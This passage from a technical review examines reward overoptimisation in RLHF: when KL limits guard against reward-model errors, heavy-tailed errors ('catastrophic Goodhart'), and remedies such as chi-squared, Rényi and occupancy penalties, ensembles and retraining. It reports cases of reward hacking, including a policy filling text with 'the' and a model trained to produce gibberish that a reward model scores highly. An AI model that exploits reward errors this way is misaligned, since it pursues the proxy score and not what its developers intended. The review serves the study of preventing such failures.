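*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the problem of new situations as a safeguard. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. When something new happens, the agent can't exclude models that predict a reward of −L from then on, just as the ideal imitator can't exclude models in which people suddenly change their behaviour. If this possibility lowers the agent's expected reward to −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over.

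Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event takes b bits to describe and L is at least 2^(b + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The required L grows exponentially with b, and is more than 10^30 for an event that takes 100 bits to describe. The proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L, so at that size the limit would be almost uninformative. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it avoids harmless new actions along with harmful ones. They report no experiments.

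### Is any amount of optimisation safe?

Marklund and colleagues' model of a highly capable agent predicts disaster when the reward carries too little information, but they also prove that a small enough amount of optimisation can help. They start with a distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward, then tilt it towards a proxy reward with strength λ. However little information about the true reward the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better expected outcome than the starting distribution. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true quality.

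The proof uses a proxy that is the sum of a scaled-down copy of the true reward and independent noise. At λ = 0, the true reward rises at a rate proportional to its variance across the starting policies, so a small enough step must increase it. The proof doesn't give a safe value for λ or cover a proxy with systematic errors. Its starting point is also closer to an untrained network than to the capable language model that RLHF starts from.

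## When does a KL limit protect against errors in the reward?

A KL limit protects against errors in the reward when extreme errors are rare enough and an error's size is independent of the response's quality. When extreme errors are too common, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference and without improving at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive both results from a model in which the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility (represented by gold reward in experiments) and X is the error.

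### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0, and a light upper tail otherwise.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10^−24 | 3 × 10^−89 | Light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | Light |
| Power law, 1/x² | 0.01 | 0.0025 | Heavy |

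Doubling the threshold makes a normal variable far less likely to exceed it, but only reduces the probability to a quarter for the power-law variable. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

### Why extreme errors need so little divergence

Suppose the error makes the proxy reward follow the power law in the table, so that a response from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t². One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000, and those responses average 20,000. A new policy writes such responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its divergence is

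0.001 × ln(0.001/10^−8) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/(1 − 10^−8)) ≈ 0.011 nats

and its mean reward is higher by about 0.001 × 20,000, or 20. If rewards were normal, a gain of 20 standard deviations would take at least 200 nats.

Higher thresholds give more reward for less divergence.

| Threshold | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | KL (nats) | Added mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
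| 10,000 | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 20 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00024 | 2,000 |

Raising an event's probability from a tiny p to a small q takes at most about q × log(1/p) nats of KL divergence. If the event is a reward above t, this raises the mean reward by at least about q × t, so each unit of reward takes at most about log(1/p)/t nats. For the power law, log(1/p) is 2 log t, which grows far more slowly than t, so the ratio falls towards zero as t increases. For an exponential tail the ratio stays constant, and for a normal tail it rises.

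Utility hardly changes, because a small divergence can't move the mean of a light-tailed quantity very far. If utility is normal, the policy in the last row can change its mean by at most 0.022 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward grows without limit while utility stays at the reference policy's level.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λ × reward) is infinite for every positive λ, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist. A policy can reach any mean reward within any KL budget above zero. There is therefore no best policy, and the earlier proof that the best policy uses its whole budget no longer applies. A low measured divergence also doesn't rule out exploitation.

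The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of including one of the 1-in-100-million responses in the first row. A reader commenting on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that presents the theorem, objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses and that developers could easily spot such large rewards. The reply conceded the point for current methods but said that developers might not be able to inspect future training so easily.

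### When a weaker penalty gives higher utility

Kwa and colleagues' positive theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of utility, which means that knowing a response's utility doesn't help predict its error. If utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the best policy's mean utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Independent errors don't change how much the tilt raises mean utility at a given λ. If utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the increase equals λ. The errors only increase the divergence needed to reach that λ.

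Exponential tails are a borderline case. They count as light under the definition above, but the tilt exists only while λ is below the tail's rate of decay, so the theorem needs errors with tails lighter than exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a similar case, in which one keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. The true goal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential. As selection gets stricter, the mean of the goal rises and then levels off. The paper's formula gives a final mean of 0.90 if the average error is a tenth of the goal's range and 0.58 if it equals the whole range, compared with 0.50 for random choice.

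Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found the same division for best-of-n when true utility is bounded. As n grows, utility keeps rising towards its maximum if the errors are independent and normal, reaches a plateau if they have exponential tails on both sides, and eventually returns to the reference policy's average if they are heavy-tailed.

Utility may start to fall too late for an experiment to detect. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, utility peaked and declined before n = 512. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, a divergence of about 5.2 nats, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. A test over a limited range of divergence therefore can't show that divergence beyond that range is safe.

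### How much depends on independence

Light tails guarantee very little unless the error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues omit this assumption from the formal statement of their positive theorem, but they make clear in their discussion that the result needs it. They also give an example in which utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of utility.

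A response with no error needs a utility 10 standard deviations above the mean to reach a proxy reward of 10. A response with a utility of 1 needs an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Almost every response with an extreme score therefore has a mediocre utility and a large error. Mean utility stops improving as selection gets stricter, though Kwa and colleagues say it approaches 0 and the normal formula gives a limit of 1.

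Errors can also push utility below its starting level. Gui and colleagues prove that if normally distributed errors vary most at one level of utility, the highest scores go increasingly to responses at that level. They also ran six simulations with larger errors for worse responses. In four, utility peaked and then fell, and in the worst case it ended lower than if responses had been chosen at random. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

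Correlation between the goal and the error is less dangerous on its own. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. Selecting for the proxy raises the goal whenever the goal's variance plus its covariance with the error is positive, which is always true if the goal varies more than the error. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the goal falls.

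Dependence between the error and the goal can do much more harm when the error has heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors are more likely when the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another in which the goal falls without limit, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues also favor dependence as the explanation for the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The open reward models Kwa's group tested appeared to have light tails, and independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause a decline. However, the group doesn't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

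### Why a cap may do worse than a penalty

Kwa and colleagues argue informally that once errors in the reward are large, a cap on KL or a controller that holds KL near a target may do worse than a fixed penalty. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits need more divergence, so under a cap the policy must save divergence elsewhere. It loses much less proxy reward by giving up quality than by exploiting less often, so they expect it to give up quality and utility to end near the reference level.

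Suppose utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one in 100 million responses from the reference model has a flaw that adds 20,000 to its proxy reward without affecting its utility.

| Limit | Responses with the flaw | Gain in mean utility | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, β = 0.22 | Nearly 100% | 4.5 | 29 |
| Cap of 10 nats | 58% | Less than 0.001 | 10 |

The penalty always subtracts 0.22 units of reward per nat of divergence, so improving quality still raises the total after the penalty. If divergence is capped instead, using another nat to exploit the flaw adds about 1,100 to the proxy reward, so the best policy uses almost none of its divergence to improve quality.

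The example makes the penalty look better than it should, because real exploits usually damage the response. If the flaw made a response useless, the policy under the penalty would give useless responses nearly all the time, and the capped policy would give them 58% of the time. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome under a penalty to depend on how training proceeds, and they don't claim that a penalty is safe.

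One experiment used a controller to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy wrote reasonable text at first, but later it filled its responses with "the", and its proxy reward passed one billion. PPO can therefore find a heavy-tailed error when the reference model already writes text that triggers it mildly. The experiment didn't include a fixed penalty, so it doesn't test the argument about caps.

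### The tails of current reward models

Most measurements suggest that learned reward models have light upper tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and found that the scores were close to normally distributed. Starling 7B, another open reward model, also gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

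Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. A KL limit would discourage this because the gain is very small for that much divergence.

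Newer models give similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed or had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve in all nine additional examples. *BEACON* (2025) describes scores from a Nemotron reward model as roughly normal, with occasional extreme outliers on the low side, which a policy can't exploit.

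These fits describe the reference policy's text, and the same Skywork model makes huge errors on other text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce nonsense that the Skywork model scores highly. The nonsense scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. All 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The attack had no KL penalty, and an ordinary reference model would probably give such text an extremely low probability. A KL limit should therefore help against this kind of error, as it does against the sequence Kwa and colleagues found.

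Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tail index of toxicity scores, which is zero for tails like the normal or exponential and positive for power laws. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The raw scores run from 0 to 1 and gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would normally mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.

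Even a correct estimate may not show whether high scores are trustworthy. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using up to 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. With Starling 7B, one of the models that failed, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random choice, at a divergence of at most 2.5 nats. The spread of the top scores did not predict where a limit on n would help, but a model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted it well. The outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* also argues.

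### Programmed rewards and agent tasks

A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't produce a heavy tail. Other programmed rewards have no natural maximum. If the reward is how many times faster a program runs, a program that tricks the timer could score in the thousands.

The evidence on agent tasks consists mostly of arguments. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavier tails in open-ended environments, especially where the reward depends on real-world outcomes, but gives no measurements. Trading profit is the clearest example, because financial returns are heavy-tailed even when nobody is exploiting anything. Utility and error may then both have heavy tails, and a small KL divergence restricts neither. One co-author says that without further assumptions, utility could end up almost anywhere.

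### Does a bounded reward solve the problem?

A language model with a limit on response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution is heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well. In the example with the flaw, the error has only two values, yet it ruins the policy under a KL cap.

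Clipping the reward to a narrow range prevents catastrophic Goodhart. By the ceiling for bounded rewards, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the mean reward by at most 7% of the range. But high scores can still be poor evidence of high utility. Suppose utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the error is independent of utility and follows the 1/x² power law, and training clips the proxy reward at 10. A policy can get the maximum reward on every response at a divergence of 4.6 nats, but its mean utility rises by only 0.2. A different policy with the same divergence could raise mean utility by 3.0. In the hard-cap experiment by Cohen and colleagues, for example, rewards ran from 0 to 1 and the policy still learned to say nothing.

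Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the average reward, instead of the reward for each response, makes exploitation of reward errors worse. Once the average is close to its limit, the policy gains more by reducing its divergence than by raising the average further, and rare, extreme exploits let it keep a high average with the least divergence.

Clipping rewards can introduce new errors. A trading agent with clipped rewards may receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

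In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change by making a proxy's tails heavier. They raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. At the eighth power, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty of 1. As divergence grew, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

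Best-of-n would have chosen the same responses before and after this change, because it uses only their ranking. Under a fixed KL penalty, the size of the rewards also matters, and raising the rewards to powers made the large ones much larger relative to the penalty. So part of the collapse may have come from too weak a penalty rather than from the shape of the tail.

Normalising rewards to between 0 and 1 doesn't determine how far to trust the top scores either. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) normalise rewards this way in *Best-of-Tails* and still find it useful to adjust the selection rule for each prompt according to the shape of the upper tail. They use "heavy" differently, for prompts where many responses score close to the maximum, and they recommend more cautious selection for those prompts.

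## Which other limits work better than KL?

Limits that penalise large probability ratios can work better than KL when the proxy badly overrates rare responses. With ordinary reward models, their measured advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is small. Retraining the reward model may bring larger gains, but it requires new labels.

A remedy can seem to work just because it holds the policy back, as a stronger KL penalty would. It does more than that only if it gives a higher gold reward at the same divergence or the same proxy reward, or if it raises the peak gold reward, which stopping earlier on the same curve can't do.

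### Penalising large ratios

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

If a response becomes a million times as likely, its log ratio is only 13.8, but its ratio is a million.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the ratio matters. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε. In simplified form, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on the new policy's responses:

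E_π|error| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) × |error| ] ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²)

KL gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose a proxy overrates one response in a million by 100 and is otherwise right, so ε is 0.1. If a policy gives such responses 1% of the time, the proxy overrates its responses by 1 on average. The policy's KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, while its chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Rényi divergence covers both cases. Its order, α, sets how heavily it penalises large ratios:

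D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_{y∼π}[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1) ]

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest expected reward under a Rényi limit:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × (r(y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1)) / Z

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so responses that score below the threshold t get zero probability. At α = 2, the remaining responses gain probability linearly with reward instead of exponentially. The threshold t takes the value that makes the policy use the whole limit. The exception, as with KL, is when the limit is −log p_top or more, which lets the policy give only top-reward responses.

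The four-response example shows the effect of the change of shape. Both policies below have a proxy reward of 1.76. The second-to-last column shows their gold reward if D is really worth 0 instead of 3, and the last column shows it if B is really worth 0 instead of 1.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | KL (nats) | Gold, D overrated | Gold, B overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
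| Chi-squared optimum | 0.02, 0.40, 0.39, 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 1.37 |

When the error is on the rare response D, the chi-squared optimum has more gold reward than the tilt, both at the same proxy reward and at the same KL divergence (a gold reward of 1.12 at 0.53 nats). When the error is on the common response B, the tilt has more gold reward in both comparisons. A chi-squared limit is therefore a better choice when the proxy's worst errors are likely to be on rare responses.

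The straight line has another advantage while t is below every reward. The gain in gold reward is then exactly

Cov_ref(proxy, gold) / (m − t)

where m is the reference policy's mean proxy reward. Gold reward can't fall below its starting level in this range if the two rewards are positively correlated under the reference. With D overrated, this lasts up to a Rényi divergence of 0.88 nats at α = 2. Once t passes the lowest reward, the guarantee ends. At 3.00 nats the policy always answers D and the gold reward is zero, just as under KL. If rewards have a long lower tail, t passes the lowest reward almost immediately.

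### What the theory promises

Huang and colleagues apply the idea in χPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the log ratio between policy and reference with the ratio plus its logarithm. This combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response roughly 11 times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor, compared with about 22,000 times under KL alone.

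They illustrate the difference with a reference policy that gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses are worth 1 and 0, and everything else is worth 0. Suppose each rare response has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse their values. If it does, at β = 0.05 the policy produced by the exponential tilt gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and its average gold reward is 0.02. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and its average gold reward is 0.50.

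Much of that difference comes from using the same β for both. If β rises to 0.15, the tilt's reward is 0.47. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every value of β.

The general theorem for χPO guarantees that, given enough comparisons, the method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. The best rate requires a β suited to the policy one hopes to match, and nobody knows how to choose that β from the data. The bound on the shortfall also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and a range of 5 multiplies it by about 22,000.

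The case for replacing KL is weaker when training keeps collecting new comparisons. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study a family of penalties that includes KL and the chi-squared–KL combination. They prove that, for every penalty in the family, the total shortfall on the penalised objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

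A limit on ratios can also hinder learning. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it needs ratios of 1,000, so this kind of limit suits a reference that is already capable.

### Limiting the states an agent reaches

For an agent that acts over many steps, limiting which states it reaches can matter more than changing the type of divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the penalty to the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions the policy visits. In its example from a diabetes treatment simulator, a proxy that counts the cost of insulin favours slightly smaller doses. Each dose looks normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

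If the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) ]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward, and χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees that gold reward has risen. The result applies only if the new policy reaches no state-action pair that the reference policy never reaches.

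The table shows the median gold reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Reference | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
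| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot, RLHF | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalising occupancy. Replacing KL with chi-squared on actions alone did not help. The chatbot has no separate occupancy result because each whole response counts as one action, which makes penalising occupancy the same as penalising actions.

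Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 on the chatbot task, but the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. Training with no penalty gave 9.16, so using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. The comparison does test how high gold reward peaks under each penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using gold reward, which a developer would not have.

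The method estimates occupancy ratios with a second network, trained to tell the policy's states from the reference's. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this network had too little training, so policies still visited states the reference never reached. More training greatly reduced these visits.

Liu and colleagues also propose maximising the worst gold reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, but only about as well on actual gold reward. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it optimises for that case directly. Developers must still choose a correlation without knowing the true one, and the values that worked best ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks.

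### Rényi limits under heavy tails

A Rényi limit can prevent the unlimited gains in proxy reward that cause catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier power-law example, exploiting the error once in 1,000 responses takes 0.011 nats of KL divergence but 4.6 nats of Rényi divergence at α = 2. The most extreme version, used once in 100,000 responses, takes 0.00024 nats of KL divergence but 13.8 nats of Rényi divergence. More extreme exploits therefore need more Rényi divergence, even though they need less KL divergence.

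Zhang and colleagues prove a ceiling for rewards whose chance of being more than x from the mean is at most 2 exp(−(x/C)^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and θ below 1 means a heavy tail. For any policy,

gain in proxy reward ≤ C × ( 2^(1/θ) × [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 )

where c depends on α and θ. The ceiling is finite for any Rényi limit, but it applies only to the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement in gold reward.

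Power laws have even heavier tails than this theorem allows. By Hölder's inequality, a limit of order α bounds the mean reward if the average of |reward|^(α/(α−1)) is finite under the reference. This condition holds for a 1/x² tail when α is above 2, and for a 1/x^1.5 tail when α is above 3.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 in the experiment described earlier, where they raised proxy rewards to a power κ to make the tails heavy. They kept β = 1 throughout and ran each test for up to 1,500 GRPO steps. A stronger reward model supplied the gold score on 128 held-out prompts.

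With κ above 1, gold reward usually rose and then levelled off under the Rényi penalties, but collapsed under KL. Plotted against proxy reward, gold reward under the Rényi penalties kept rising over the range the policies reached. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead gave the same pattern.

A simpler explanation may be that the Rényi penalty was stronger than the KL penalty because β was fixed. A policy's Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the same β penalises the policy at least as heavily. The Rényi runs may therefore have levelled off before reaching the point where gold reward would fall. Comparing them with runs that use a separately tuned KL penalty would help to test this explanation.

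Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to find text that a reward model wrongly scored highly. A separate reward model's score rose and then fell under KL, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Here the first reward model's errors produced the heavy tail, but only because the policies were trained to find them.

Limiting probability ratios may not be enough. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, so its Rényi divergence from that model is at most log n at every order. Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward peaked and then fell as n increased.

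### Staying where the reward model is reliable

Two remedies are meant to keep the policy where the reward model works well, without relying on a fixed reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a reference that is reset during training, at β = 0.3, with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

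The paper mainly proposes penalising large gradients, which favours policies whose score changes little when their parameters change slightly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, the gradient penalty beat a KL penalty on each of three random seeds, with an average win rate of 32.6% against 30.4%. The KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across seeds, so three seeds are too few to estimate the advantage precisely.

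*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces KL with a penalty on shifts in the overall distribution of responses. It reports better results than with KL, which it attributes to the policy having more freedom to vary its responses. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that some changes add KL divergence without affecting either reward.

### Using several reward models

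As described earlier, conservative ensembles of reward models worked well with a weak KL penalty, but did not eliminate overoptimisation on their own.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives a formula for how cautious to be:

effective reward = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

The average is over the plausible reward models, and β is the KL penalty. If four models score a response 3 and a fifth scores it −1, the mean is 2.2, but at β = 1 the effective reward is 0.54. The effective reward approaches the lowest score as β falls towards zero, and the mean as β grows.

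The paper derives this version by assuming the worst plausible reward, with a KL penalty on implausible ones. Treating uncertainty as Bayesian inference gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. The example's effective reward is then 2.78, so disagreement raises the score. A developer therefore has to choose pessimism, because it doesn't follow from uncertainty alone.

Pessimism can't correct errors that all the models share. If all five models give D a score of 3, its effective reward is 3, whatever D is worth. Fein and colleagues' five reward models, for example, all scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged ones. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%.

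Liu and colleagues recently tested an ensemble in an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's gold reward.

### Capping parts of the reward

When a reward is a sum of several scores, a developer can cap the average of each score r_i. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023. Each cap has a multiplier μ_i, and the policy maximises the sum of (1 − μ_i) × r_i. A score below its cap keeps its full weight. When a score reaches its cap, its multiplier rises until increasing that score further no longer improves the total.

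If there is only one reward score, capping its average is no better than using a smaller KL budget. The exponential tilt reaches any given average reward with the least KL divergence, so both limits lead to the same family of policies.

When a proxy reward combines several scores, capping one can leave more divergence for the others. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of a quality score and a length score, which are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the gold reward counts only quality. With a budget of 4 nats, the policy with the highest proxy reward raises each score by 2. If the rise in length is capped at 0.5, length uses only 0.125 nats and quality can rise by 2.78. The gold reward is then higher at the same divergence, even though the gain in proxy reward falls from 4 to 3.28.

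This works only if the developer caps the right score at the right level. Capping quality by mistake would limit its rise to 0.5. Complementary slackness also applies, so the policy reaches any cap that constrains it, and a cap set too high allows overoptimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues object that such constraints just move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

### Retraining the reward model

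Retraining adds information about the responses the policy now gives, which no limit on a fixed reward can do. By Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same total divergence into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward, where d is √KL and β is again a fitted coefficient. The distance d at which the gold reward peaks becomes k times as large, so the divergence there is k² times as large and the peak gold reward is k times as high. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would move the peak from 7.4 nats to 118 and raise its gold reward from 1.36 to 5.44.

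The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay constant, that distances add up, and that each round is long enough for the formula to hold. Without a minimum length, it would predict unlimited improvement from ever shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues' gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, which suggests that the calculation overestimates the improvement. Retraining also doesn't change the loss from independent noise, since Gao and colleagues attribute that loss to α.

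Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, arguing that retraining the reward model can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. They call this alignment collapse. The policy's responses determine the next reward model's training data, so a policy that exploits an error also changes that data. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

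One remedy adds a term for how each response would change the next reward model. If the current reward model overrates a response and new labels would correct the error, the term lowers the response's value now. In tests on toy problems and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an approximation of this term prevented collapse. The exact term can also reward a response for pushing the next reward model towards higher scores, whether or not those scores are accurate. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit and reaches it after every policy update, which large neural networks do not guarantee.
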